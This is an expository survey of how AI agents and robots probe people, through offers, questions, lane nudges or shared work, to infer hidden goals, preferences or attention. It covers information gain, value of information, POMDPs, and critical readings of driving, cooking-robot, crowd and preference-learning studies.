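# When AI agents act on people to learn what they want or will do

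## What counts as probing a person

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as booking a flight or steering a car, without step-by-step instruction. An agent that works for or near people often lacks information about them that it needs to choose the right action. For example, a user might ask a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon on Thursday. One flight is direct and expensive, another is cheap with a long stop, and the user hasn't said whether speed or price matters more. To find out, the assistant can study the user's past bookings, ask, or offer the direct flight first and see whether the user accepts.

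Studying past bookings is passive inference, which means learning about a person only from what they do anyway. It takes no effort from the user, but it can mislead, since five direct flights in a row are weak evidence of a traveler's preferences if an employer paid for them. Asking and offering are different because the assistant is trying to produce a reaction it can learn from. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry et al., 2016) makes this distinction for robots. According to the paper, most earlier systems watched people and updated an estimate, while its own system planned actions that "probe the user", such as a car nudging into a lane to test the driver already there. The robot does this to learn about the person's hidden state, meaning anything about them it cannot observe directly, such as a goal, a preference or whether they are paying attention.

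A probe is an action or question that an agent chooses at least partly to learn about a person from their reaction. The definition covers the assistant's question and its offer, as well as randomised tests that a company runs on its users, if an agent chooses the tests for this reason.

### The reason for the action

That definition depends on why the agent chose the action, and it is awkward to talk about software having reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that requires no view about machine minds. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone,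 so the money was his reason. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the car's destruction is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

The same test applies when the goal is to learn the user's preference rather than to collect the insurance money. Suppose the assistant offers the fast flight first only to find out what the user likes. It would have no reason to start with the fast flight if starting with the cheap one were sure to reveal the preference equally well, so the offer is a probe.

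Suppose instead that an assistant always lists flights by departure time. The fast flight happens to leave first, the user picks it, and the assistant learns exactly as much as in the previous example. But the assistant would still list flights by departure time if every other order were sure to teach it the same thing, because listing them that way makes the list easy to read. It got the information by accident, and using it afterwards is passive inference.

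An action is harder to classify when the agent has mixed motives. Suppose that only two seats remain at the fast flight's fare, so an early yes is worth 2 points to the user, and that the user's reaction is worth another 2 for what it reveals. Leading with an expensive flight irritates people, which subtracts 1 point. The offer therefore scores 3, while opening with the cheap flight scores 0. Without either one of the benefits, the offer would still win with a score of 1. If we test each benefit by asking whether the assistant would have made the offer without it, neither counts as a reason, which can't be right. Ward and colleagues instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative at least as good if they were added to it. Opening with the cheap flight would score 2 with either the knowledge or the seat added, and 4 with both, so only adding both is enough. Both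 outcomes are therefore part of the reason for the offer, and because one of them is learning, the offer is a probe.

A question can fail the test. If an assistant asks "How was your last trip?" only because its script calls for a pleasantry, it would ask even if it already had the answer, so the question is not a probe. It would become one if the developers kept the line because the answers help predict what users will pay for.

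The test depends on the agent's own model of the situation, so an action can count as a probe even if it reveals nothing. An assistant that makes an offer to tell two kinds of user apart has still probed if both kinds always accept. It also follows that two assistants can send the same offer, word for word, when only one of them is probing. Ward and colleagues give a version of the test that relies on behaviour alone, by checking how the agent adapts when circumstances change. It matches the version based on the agent's own model only if the agent adapts optimally, which real systems often don't do.

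### Belief and information gain

The assistant's belief is the probability it gives each possible hidden state. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the user is either a speed-lover or a price-lover, and past bookings leave the assistant at 50/50. To learn from an offer, the assistant also needs a user model, an estimate of how each kind of person would react. Here the user model gives a speed-lover a 0.9 probability of accepting the fast flight and a price-lover a 0.2 probability.

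Bayes' rule updates a belief after a reaction by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that reaction under that state, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the user accepts, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for speed and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for price. They sum to 0.55, the overall chance of a yes, so the new belief in speed is 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%. If the user declines, the products are 0.05 and 0.40, and the belief in price rises to 89%. A refusal is slightly stronger evidence because, in this model, users who prefer a low price accept more often (20%) than users who prefer speed decline (10%).

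Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief b over hidden states θ,

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ),

and the unit is the bit. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit and certainty has 0. After a yes the assistant's entropy is 0.68 bits, after a no it is 0.50, and weighting these by how likely each reply is gives 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, here 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits. For comparison, a plain question that either kind of user answers correctly 95% of the time yields 0.71 bits. Sadigh and colleagues made this fall in entropy part of what their robot maximised, alongside its ordinary driving goals.

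Some uncertainty will remain whatever the assistant does. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which learning can reduce, from aleatory uncertainty, which no knowledge can reduce, and classes uncertainty about other drivers' internal states as epistemic. Uncertainty about the traveller's taste for speed is also epistemic. The one-in-ten chance that a traveller who prefers speed turns down the fast flight on a whim is, for practical purposes, aleatory.

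### What the information is worth

Information gain doesn't account for what the agent will do with what it learns. Suppose a right booking is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one 0. Booking at once on a 50/50 belief has an expected value of 5. If the assistant makes the offer first and books according to the reaction, it gets 90% of speed-lovers and 80% of price-lovers right, or 85% overall, so the expected value rises to 8.5. Asking the question raises it to 9.5. The value of information is the increase over booking at once, which is 3.5 for the offer and 4.5 for the question. This is an old idea in decision theory. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper on *information value theory* showed how to calculate the value of removing or reducing any uncertainty in a decision.

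A probe also burdens the user. Suppose the offer has a burden of 1, because the user has to read about an expensive flight and perhaps turn it down, and the question has a burden of 0.5. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a rule for assistants based on language models. The assistant calculates the value of each candidate question and subtracts its burden on the user. If the best result is positive, the assistant asks that question; otherwise, it acts. With these numbers, it should ask. But if the user is driving or would find the question intrusive, the question's burden might be 2.5, and the offer would be the better choice.

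| Option | Information gain (bits) | Expected value before cost | Net value, question costs 0.5 | Net value, question costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Offer the fast flight first | 0.40 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Ask the question | 0.71 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The information gain column is the same in both situations. Some systems handle this by subtracting a penalty from the bits, but even a lot of information is useless if it can't change what the assistant does. Suppose past bookings had already made the assistant 95% sure that the user prefers speed. The offer would still provide about 0.09 bits of information on average, although a refusal would leave the assistant less sure than before, raising entropy from 0.29 to 0.88 bits. Even after a refusal, the assistant would still be 70% sure that the user prefers speed, so it would book the fast flight whatever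 the user replied. The expected value is 9.5 with or without the offer, so making the offer burdens the user without improving the booking.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this case with a benchmark in which an assistant has to draw up a plan while another party holds facts missing from the records. A solver calculates the value of each fact as the regret that not knowing it can cause. Some facts are controls, which have no value because learning them doesn't change the plan.

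The two measures also diverge when the stakes differ. Dong and colleagues ran a guessing game in two versions, one with 100 possible animals and a prize of 1, the other with 15 possible diseases and a prize of 10. If all candidates start out equally likely, the animal game holds more uncertainty (6.6 bits against 3.9), so an agent seeking only information would have more to gain there, even though a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as much. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered this game, a flight-choice task and an online shop at several levels of cost.

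*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of a question equals its information gain when the reward for doing the task is replaced with a reward for holding a confident belief and all penalties are set to zero. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent whose only job is to learn something. For an assistant with a task to do, it tends to lead to too many questions. The paper compares two versions of one system on ambiguous questions, one based on value and the other on information gain, with a penalty for messages subtracted in both. With a small language model, in conversations that ended once the assistant answered, the value version reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version went on to as many as 9 questions and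 stayed below 0.54. When users could correct a bad answer, the information-gain version scored slightly higher, 0.58 to 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for the other. Language models played the users throughout, so we can only guess how much patience this would save real people.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) points out a related problem with robots. A robot that maximises information gain may over-explore whatever it is uncertain about, even where the person is unlikely to reveal their goal. The researchers are promoting a rival method, but their warning follows from the information-gain formula.

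Booking the fast flight without asking is a probe if the assistant does it because it expects a complaint to tell it what it would otherwise have asked. Suppose cancelling is free and a user who dislikes the booking always complains, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1. If the booking is wrong half the time, its expected value is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, which is higher than the 9.0 for asking, even when the question is little trouble to answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include the possibility of such corrections in the value of acting.

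Free information never makes an ideal chooser's decision worse, because the chooser can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. The proof by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rests on conditions that are easy to overlook. Asking must leave the available actions unchanged, which fails if the cheap seat sells out while the user thinks. The agent must be ready to change its choice, because an answer is useless to an assistant that will book the same flight regardless. And people must react as often as the user model predicts. Suppose price-lovers accept the fast flight 70% of the time, perhaps because it came first and looked like a recommendation. An assistant that still assumes 20% takes each yes as strong evidence that the user prefers speed, and books accordingly. It is right for 90% of speed-lovers but only 30% of price-lovers. The expected value is 6 instead of the 8.5 the assistant calculated,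 and subtracting 1 for asking leaves the same expected value as booking by coin toss.

### Planning with a hidden state

So far the assistant has made one probe and then one booking. Real interactions continue over many steps, and the standard framework for them is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the situation changes over time and the agent never sees all of it. The designer specifies the possible states (here, the user's taste and which seats are left), the actions (offer, ask, book), how each action may change the state, what the agent may observe afterwards and how likely each observation is, and a reward for each outcome. The agent keeps a belief over the states, updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and follows a plan that assigns an action to every belief it might hold.

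Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, see it as a strength of this framework that it does not separate acting to change the world from acting to learn about it, since nearly every action does some of both. An ideal planner gets no reward for knowledge itself, so it probes only when doing so improves later decisions enough to make up for any reward lost. Ward and colleagues' test still applies to such a planner. The test is whether the planner's first choice would still rank highest if another action supplied the same knowledge.

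The best-known illustration is a puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It may listen first, losing 1 point each time, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After listening once, it is 85% sure where the tiger is, but opening the other door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, it is 97% sure, and the expected value rises to about +6.7. The best plan is to listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door. If listening is only 65% reliable, the lead must be five. Similarly, an agent deciding whether to buy a non-refundable ticket for a user would ask more questions if the user's answers were vague than if they were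 clear.

"Later decisions" can extend far into the future. If the traveller's preference holds for the next ten trips, the question is worth 45 instead of 4.5, and the offer is worth 35. The question is now the better choice even if asking it subtracts 2.5, and it would still be better if asking subtracted 10. The longer an agent expects to deal with someone, the more probing this calculation justifies at the start.

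Working out the ideal plan is hard. If the assistant has ten possible messages and the user has two possible replies to each, a complete plan for three turns has to name a message for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, which makes ten million possible plans. Five turns bring 31 situations and 10³¹ plans. Clever methods skip most of these, but Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their own exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists expect no fast general method for such problems. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that even a fast method that always comes within a fixed factor of the optimum is unlikely to exist, and for some variants it provably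 does not.

Engineers work without guarantees. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, Kurniawati (2021) recounts that most test problems once had fewer than 30 states and still took many hours to solve. The breakthrough was to plan only for a sample of the beliefs that the agent could reach. The first such method to do well on a large problem handled 870 states in about 50 hours, and its successors made the framework practical for many real robots.

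These shortcuts affect how much an agent probes. Some plan from the current estimate and so never probe deliberately, a criticism Sadigh and colleagues made of earlier work on robots and people. Their own method adds information gain as a goal, with a weight they chose by experiment, so the amount of probing depends partly on that weight. The language-model assistants described above look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted. The tiger puzzle illustrates the problem if the agent can also leave with nothing, an option the original lacks. After one listen, opening either door still has a negative expected reward, so the agent would leave whatever it heard. Two listens agree about three times in four, and opening a door only when they agree earns about 3 on average, after subtracting 1 for each listen. A planner that looks one step ahead gives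 the first listen a value of zero before the deduction, so it leaves without listening.

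## Actions that make people reveal their intentions

Rewarding a planner for gaining information makes it probe, even if it plans only a short way ahead. Sadigh and colleagues used this principle to design a self-driving car that shares the road with a human driver, who may be attentive or distracted. The car can measure how the other vehicle moves but can't detect whether the driver is looking at a phone, and on an open road attentive and distracted drivers may move in much the same way. The method therefore searches for actions that would make the two kinds of driver react differently.

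### How the car chooses a probe

The car first needs a user model for each kind of driver. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that drivers choose the steering and acceleration that score best on a personal reward function, which rewards good speed and keeping to the middle of the lane and penalises getting close to other cars. They estimated how much each item matters from the way people drove in a simulator, which produced one generic driver. They then made two versions of it by hand, giving the distracted driver less concern for collisions. The distracted driver is an educated guess because they did not fit it to the behaviour of distracted people.

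Real drivers don't always take the best option, so the model makes lower-scoring actions exponentially less likely. In an invented example, the car nudges towards the next lane, and the driver there can brake or keep going. Both attentive and distracted drivers lose 1 point for braking, because it wastes time. An attentive driver loses 3 points for keeping going, but a distracted driver loses only 0.5, because the distracted driver's score barely reflects the risk of a crash. The attentive driver then has an 88% chance of braking and the distracted driver 38%. If the car starts by assigning each type a 50% probability, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "distracted" to 84% if the driver keeps going, and the probability of "attentive" to 70% if the driver brakes.

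If the car had stayed in its lane, neither driver would have lost points by continuing. Both would have continued with the same probability, 73%, so the car would have learned nothing, however long it watched.

The car's reward for learning is the fall in entropy at each step. Over a plan of N steps the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

H(b₀) − H(b_N),

the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty at the end of the plan. The car can't change the first term, so it looks for the actions with the lowest expected uncertainty at the end. In the example, nudging lowers the entropy by 0.21 bits on average.

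To compare plans, the car must predict how the driver would respond to each one. Although the belief update allows for lapses, the prediction assumes that the driver knows the car's plan over the whole horizon and responds to it perfectly. In the example, the planner would predict that every attentive driver brakes and every distracted one keeps going, giving a gain of 0.24 bits instead of 0.21. An optimiser then works out how small changes to the car's steering and speed would alter the driver's best response, and adjusts the plan to lower the expected uncertainty. The car carries out only the first step, observes the driver and plans again, which engineers call model predictive control. This lets the car abandon a plan as soon as the driver does something unexpected.

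A car with no other reward might cause a near-crash if the reactions were revealing enough. Sadigh and colleagues therefore added the ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions, multiplied by a weight λ:

r = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal.

If the nudge lowers the driving reward by 1, it is worthwhile only when λ is below 0.21. No principle determines how many points of driving reward one bit of information is worth. Safety is also only one term in the sum, so enough information could in theory outweigh it.

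Some planners value a probe by its expected effect on the driving, so they don't need a separate weight for information. In a test from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car joins a main road from a ramp while another car, whose driver is either cautious or aggressive, approaches the same spot. After 0.8 seconds, the merging car speeds up to test whether the driver yields. This briefly takes it further from its intended motion, but the planner accepts the deviation because knowing the driver's type should improve the manoeuvre as a whole. The driver yields, and the planner infers that the driver is cautious. Researchers are still studying how to balance probing against getting on with the task, the question behind the title of *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026).

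### Nudging, braking and inching forward

Sadigh and colleagues first tested their method on simulated drivers in three situations. In the first, on a highway, the car nudged into the lane of a driver beside it. An attentive driver would slow down, or speed up if aggressive, while a distracted one would hold the same speed and drift closer. In the second, the car braked in front of a following driver, and a distracted driver had more trouble keeping a safe distance. In the third, the car inched into an intersection to test whether the other driver would slow down. For comparison, a passive car stayed in its lane, drove straight on or waited, and updated its estimate of the driver from whatever happened. It sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, and vice versa.

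The optimisation produced both these manoeuvres and the car's behaviour afterwards, without anyone programming each manoeuvre individually. In later tests with real people, when a driver seemed distracted, the car moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped and backed up at the intersection.

Sometimes a passive observer will be wrong no matter how long it waits. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a simulated driver who wants to travel at 90 km/h but is following a self-driving car at 72. A driver stuck behind a slower car looks just like a driver who is happy at that speed. After 50 seconds, a self-driving car that only observed estimated the driver's desired speed at 71 km/h, roughly its own speed. One that spent half its time on actions likely to change its estimate put it at 85 km/h. The difference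 mattered because the car was meant to slow down in front of drivers who wanted to exceed 83 km/h, to encourage them to move to the faster lane. Only the probing car would have identified this driver as one of them.

A person's first reaction can also be misleading. In an example in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car is merging next to a driver who may be aggressive, neutral or cooperative. The driver's first reaction to the car's probe makes "aggressive" seem more likely, so the car takes more care to keep the manoeuvre safe. As the interaction continues, the driver turns out to be cooperative, and the car becomes less cautious.

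### What eight drivers can show

Sadigh and colleagues then tested the method on eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. Each person drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and encountered both the probing car and the passive one. The probability that the car assigned to the driver being attentive averaged .66 when the driver was attentive and .34 when the driver was distracted.

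These averages combine the probing car with the passive car. Follow-up tests showed that the probing car gave attentive drivers a higher probability, and distracted drivers a lower one, than the passive car did. So the probing car's averages must have been further apart than .66 and .34, and the passive car's closer together.

The reported statistics look far too strong for a study of eight people. The paper gives F = 3,080.3 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers, and F = 1,444.8 for the interaction, which tests whether that difference depended on the method. An F value compares the size of an effect with the unexplained variation around it. If each driver had contributed one average per condition, an F of 3,080 would mean that the gap of .32 varied between drivers with a standard deviation of less than .02. People playing a phone game vary more than that. The paper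 doesn't give the degrees of freedom, which would show how many observations the test counted, but the analysis included time as a variable, so it probably treated many moments of each drive as separate observations. These aren't independent, because the car calculates each belief from the one before, and even a thousand readings from one driver are very little evidence about other drivers.

Even a sample of eight can provide evidence, because chance alone would make all eight drivers shift in the same direction less than 1% of the time. Comparing each driver with themselves also removes differences in skill. The study is reasonable evidence that probing helps to separate two very different states in young people who follow instructions in a simulator. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be on a road, or whether the car could detect a driver who is merely daydreaming. The researchers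 didn't test whether people accept being probed, but they acknowledged that some might not react well and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer version of the work published in 2018, extends the method from driving style to drivers' intentions. It also reports that probing makes the car more efficient, so the information is useful for more than labelling the driver correctly.

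### Moments that separate one goal from another

Nudging works partly because drivers have to respond quickly when a car drifts into their lane. Many shared tasks are slower, and their early steps can serve several goals. Someone who gets out lettuce, tomatoes and onions may be making a salad or a stew. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* addresses such cases by looking for critical decision points, states in which different goals call for different next actions. Once all the shared ingredients are on the table, the cook puts kale in a bowl for a salad or in a pan for a stew.

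To find these points, the robot needs a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a collection of ways in which a person might pursue it. Averaging over the collection for goal i gives πᵢ, a probability for each possible next action. The robot then measures how much these probabilities differ for every pair of goals and adds up the results:

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j,

where D is a distance between two sets of probabilities. A state s is a critical decision point if M(s) exceeds a chosen threshold.

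The travel assistant could use the same measure if it and the user filled in a booking form together. On the passport page, speed-lovers and price-lovers do the same thing, so the disagreement is 0. On the page that lists flights, speed-lovers pick the fast flight with probability 0.9 and price-lovers with probability 0.2. If the disagreement D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities for each flight, it is 0.7 on this page. The assistant should therefore fill in the passport page itself and leave the choice of flight to the user.

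Unlike information gain, M doesn't depend on what the robot already believes. The flight page would still score 0.7 if the assistant were already almost sure of the user's taste. This makes critical points easy to calculate in advance, but the robot can't use M alone to decide when to stop. The cooking robot uses a related measure, which compares the goals suggested by the actions so far with those suggested by each imagined continuation.

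The robot brings people to critical points largely by doing part of the shared work. In the cooking task, the robot and the person take turns, and no action can be repeated. If the robot fetches the water and the spoon, the person has fewer neutral actions left, so their next move is more likely to reveal the dish. The planner looks four moves ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each turn, and favours actions that fit many recipes and make the person's later choices informative. (The paper's general formula adds M to a cost that the planner minimises, which taken literally would steer the robot away from critical points, but the text makes clear that the aim is the opposite.) By Ward and colleagues' test, fetching the spoon is a probe if the robot chose it partly because of what the person would do next, even though it would look like ordinary help to an observer.

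The experiments covered 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps if neither partner wasted any. The researchers compared their method with three others. One combined information gain with a reward for acting on the most likely recipe. Another looked for critical points but ignored the history of the meal. The third, Bayesian Delegation, updated its belief from what the cook did and acted on the most likely recipe, without trying to prompt a revealing action.

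| Method | Extra steps, simulated cooks | Extra steps, robot trial, smoothie | Extra steps, robot trial, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points, using history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain plus likeliest recipe | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical points, ignoring history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

These are large differences, but the cooks in the main experiment were simulated. They followed the same recipe structures that the researchers used to generate 300,000 training examples for the robot's goal predictor, so the user model was about as good as it could be. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, changed their minds or paused. In the trials with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook, and there were only two meals. We don't yet know how well the method would work with someone who interrupts their cooking to do something else.

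The same idea can work against someone who wants to keep a goal secret. In a game of hide-and-seek, a hider follows one of several routes and dodges whenever the seeker comes into view. A robot seeker lets itself be seen so that the hider flees towards a critical point, a place on the map where the routes diverge. The robot then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. This tactic depends on the hider believing that it has got away. In simulation, it caught the hider faster than random exploration or simple pursuit on all four maps. In a real room, with a researcher steering the hider, it took 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 for pursuit and 66 for random exploration.

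### Why information gain alone makes a poor helper

Suppose the robot gives salad and stew equal probability. It could put the lettuce in the pan. A cook making stew would carry on and a cook making salad would take the lettuce out, so the reaction would yield 1 bit of information, enough to settle the question. But half the time the robot would be wrong, wasting one of its own steps and one of the cook's. The robot could instead fetch the last shared ingredient and wait for the cook to add the kale. If the cook does something neutral one time in ten, this yields only 0.9 bits, but it wastes no steps. A robot that maximises information gain would put the lettuce in the pan, wasting an average of one step per meal to gain an extra 0.1 bits.

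The information-gain robot in the real trials made mistakes of this sort, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie and a tomato for a parfait. The 7.02 extra steps in simulation are weaker evidence against information gain than they seem, because that robot also earned a reward for acting on the most likely of 30 recipes, which is often the wrong one early in a meal. Bayesian Delegation, which committed to the most likely recipe without seeking information, did even worse, so committing too early probably explains many of the extra steps.

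The researchers also tested their method with each half of its objective removed in turn. A robot that only did widely useful work took many needless steps but predicted the recipe well. With only the belief term, it took fewer needless steps but predicted poorly. Much of the information therefore seems to have come from the widely useful work, which left the cook to do the steps that revealed the recipe.

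### Probing a crowd

A robot in a public place has to divide its time among many people. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, built a simulated robot that estimates the personalities of up to 100 simulated people as they walk around. Each personality consists of three scores, taken from a theory by Hans Eysenck, that influence how readily the person gives way. The planner adds up the expected information gain for everyone within range, so the robot tends to turn towards strangers and ignore people whose personalities it has already estimated with confidence.

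Probing reduced the error in the estimates by an average of 29.2% compared with only watching. The benefit was greatest when few people were around. With one person in a ring-shaped corridor, the average error was 1.67 with probing and 3.46 without it, but with 100 people the errors were 1.85 and 2.13. People in a crowd reveal a lot without a robot's help because they get in each other's way. The lone person had 2,029 close encounters with the probing robot and only 82 with the passive one.

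In a separate test, 20 adults watched simulations and tried to classify marked figures as aggressive or shy. They were right 81.5% of the time when the robot in the scene was probing and 63.9% when it was passive. The viewers didn't rely on the robot's user model, so the probes must have brought out differences that were visible without it.

The same 20 adults also played a game in which they moved a dot through a crowd and tried to behave as they would in daily life. Nobody told them that one of the other dots might be a robot. A questionnaire sorted the players into two personality groups, and the robot's estimates put 14 of the 20 in the right group. Calling everyone aggressive would have been right for 11. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.47 between estimated and measured traits, with p < 0.001. With 20 independent pairs, the p-value would be about 0.02, so the test apparently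 counted each person's three traits separately. Afterwards, 80% of the players said that no other dot had behaved unacceptably. Their answers are weak evidence about whether people would accept such a robot, because Ji and colleagues had made it less forward for this test and the players were judging dots in a game without knowing that one was studying them.

### People who change their minds

All these methods rely on the hidden state staying the same, and a robot that has become sure of a person's goal can be slow to notice a change. Suppose the travel assistant is 99.9% sure that the user prefers speed. Then the user's employer stops paying for flights, and the user starts to prefer low prices. A user who prefers low prices is eight times as likely to refuse a fast flight as one who prefers speed, but the assistant would still need four refusals in a row before it considered a preference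 for low prices more likely. If it allowed a 5% chance before each offer that the user's preference had changed, two refusals would be enough. But it would then never become quite sure, and would always have some reason to probe again.

*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a cooking robot a more direct way to notice that the cook has changed goals. The robot keeps several selections of the cook's past actions, each a guess about which actions still matter. As long as one selection fits a known recipe, the robot assumes that the goal hasn't changed. If none fits, it infers that the goal has changed, discards the actions that the fewest recipes share, and looks for a recipe that fits the rest. In a demonstration, a researcher started a berry smoothie and then decided to make a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the yogurt went into a glass instead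 of the blender. It then went back to work that suited several possible recipes, so that the cook's next action would narrow them down.

Ghose and colleagues tested this with simulated cooks who switched once from one recipe to another, covering all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. Some cooks made a mistake at one step in ten. The robot settled on the new recipe sooner than a passive method that allowed for changing goals but relied on a short history of actions. Two probing methods designed for fixed goals, one based on critical points and one on information gain, often missed the switch.

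When the cooks didn't switch, the passive method made its last wrong guess around the middle of the meal, about as early as the new method and earlier than both of the older probing methods. Probing can therefore be slower than watching, even under the conditions it was designed for. Knowing which actions belong to which goals seems to have mattered more here than provoking new actions.

### When the user model is wrong

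An agent can learn from a probe only what its user model can interpret. An attentive but stubborn driver might see the car nudging in and refuse to give way. The model in the earlier example contains no such person, so the car becomes 84% sure that the driver is distracted. If the driver holds firm through three nudges, its confidence rises to 99%. More probing makes the error worse because the car interprets every reaction with the same faulty model. The car in Sadigh and colleagues' tests backed away from drivers it took to be distracted, so this mistake would only slow it down. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a distracted driver happens to brake for some other reason, the car becomes more confident that it can safely move in.

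Probing can make a robot much more certain about people without making it equally accurate. In Ji and colleagues' simulations, probing reduced uncertainty by 79.9% but error by only 29.2%. With five people in the ring-shaped corridor, the probing robot's average entropy fell to 0.003, which is almost complete certainty, but its error was still 2.2. The passive robot remained very unsure and had an error of 2.8. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, since the robot chose from a fixed set of personalities and the simulated people moved with some randomness. The probing robot would still score almost perfectly under a reward for lowering entropy.

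Ji and colleagues also deliberately gave the robot an inaccurate model of people. The simulated people moved according to one set of rules, while the robot predicted their movements with a neural network that only approximated those rules. The robot could still separate shy, normal and aggressive people into groups, but it classed the normal ones as overly aggressive. This might be good enough for a robot that only needs to know who will give way first, but it would be a serious fault if someone used the label to judge a person.

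That possibility is realistic, because the researchers hope to use such robots in diagnosing autism. They had seven autistic participants aged 9 to 20 and eight others aged 10 to 16 play a version of the crowd game. The robot's estimates for the autistic group were more extreme and more certain. The researchers attribute this to repetitive behaviour, since any steady pattern of play pushes the estimate towards an extreme. But the autistic group was mostly male and the other group mostly female, and their intelligence scores differed widely. One participant without autism, whose intelligence score was far below the rest of that group, also received an extreme estimate. The researchers stopped describing the estimates as personality in this setting. The estimates reflect some difference between the players, but with 15 people and so many differences between the groups, we can't tell which one.

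The goal-switching robot has a partial safeguard, since it checks whether any known recipe fits what the cook has done. But when none fits, it treats the mismatch as a change of mind. Making a dish that isn't on the robot's list would cause the same mismatch, and picking up the wrong jar might too. If the robot asked, the cook could explain in a sentence.

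## Questions that reveal preferences

An agent has to decide what to ask, because people answer some questions much better than others. Few travellers know how many euros an hour of their time is worth, but most can choose between two particular flights. Asking for that value and offering that choice are both preference queries, meaning open questions or choices that an agent puts to a person to learn what they want.

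### Learning from comparisons

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a program that learns a person's preferences by showing them two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to change lanes, and asking which is better. They used comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate the driving they want or to score a manoeuvre numerically.

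The method assumes that the person's reward for an option ξ is a weighted sum of its features:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Each φ measures one feature, and the weights w are the hidden state. For a flight, the features might be hours of travel and price in hundreds of euros, both counted as negative. Suppose a speed-lover gives time a weight of 0.8 and price a weight of 0.2, and a price-lover does the reverse. The assistant offers a direct flight (3 hours, €600) and one with a stop (8 hours, €100). For the speed-lover, the direct flight scores −(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6) = −3.6 and the one with a stop scores −6.6. For the price-lover, the scores are −5.4 and −2.4.

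As in the model of drivers, lower-scoring choices are less likely but still possible:

P(choose A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

With a gap of 3 points, each kind of user picks the flight that suits them better 95% of the time. If the assistant starts at 50/50 and the user picks the direct flight, its belief that the user prefers speed rises to 95%. A real system considers many more combinations of weights, usually by keeping a large sample of them, but it updates its beliefs in the same way.

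The program also has to choose which pair to show. Each answer lowers the total of the probabilities before Bayes' rule rescales them to sum to 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes the selection rule. For each pair, the program calculates how much volume each of the two answers would remove and keeps the smaller figure. It then asks about the pair with the largest such figure, so that either answer will rule out a lot. Our two flights score 0.5, because either choice removes half the volume. If one flight were both faster and cheaper, almost everyone would pick it, and that answer would remove less than 0.01.

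In simulated driving, the 2017 method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't construct new trajectories to ask about. Sadigh and colleagues also tried it with real people, who preferred the driving that the learned weights produced. But the method learned very similar weights for most of them, so the study didn't show that it could tailor driving to an individual. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) attributed the similarity to the limited features and simulator.

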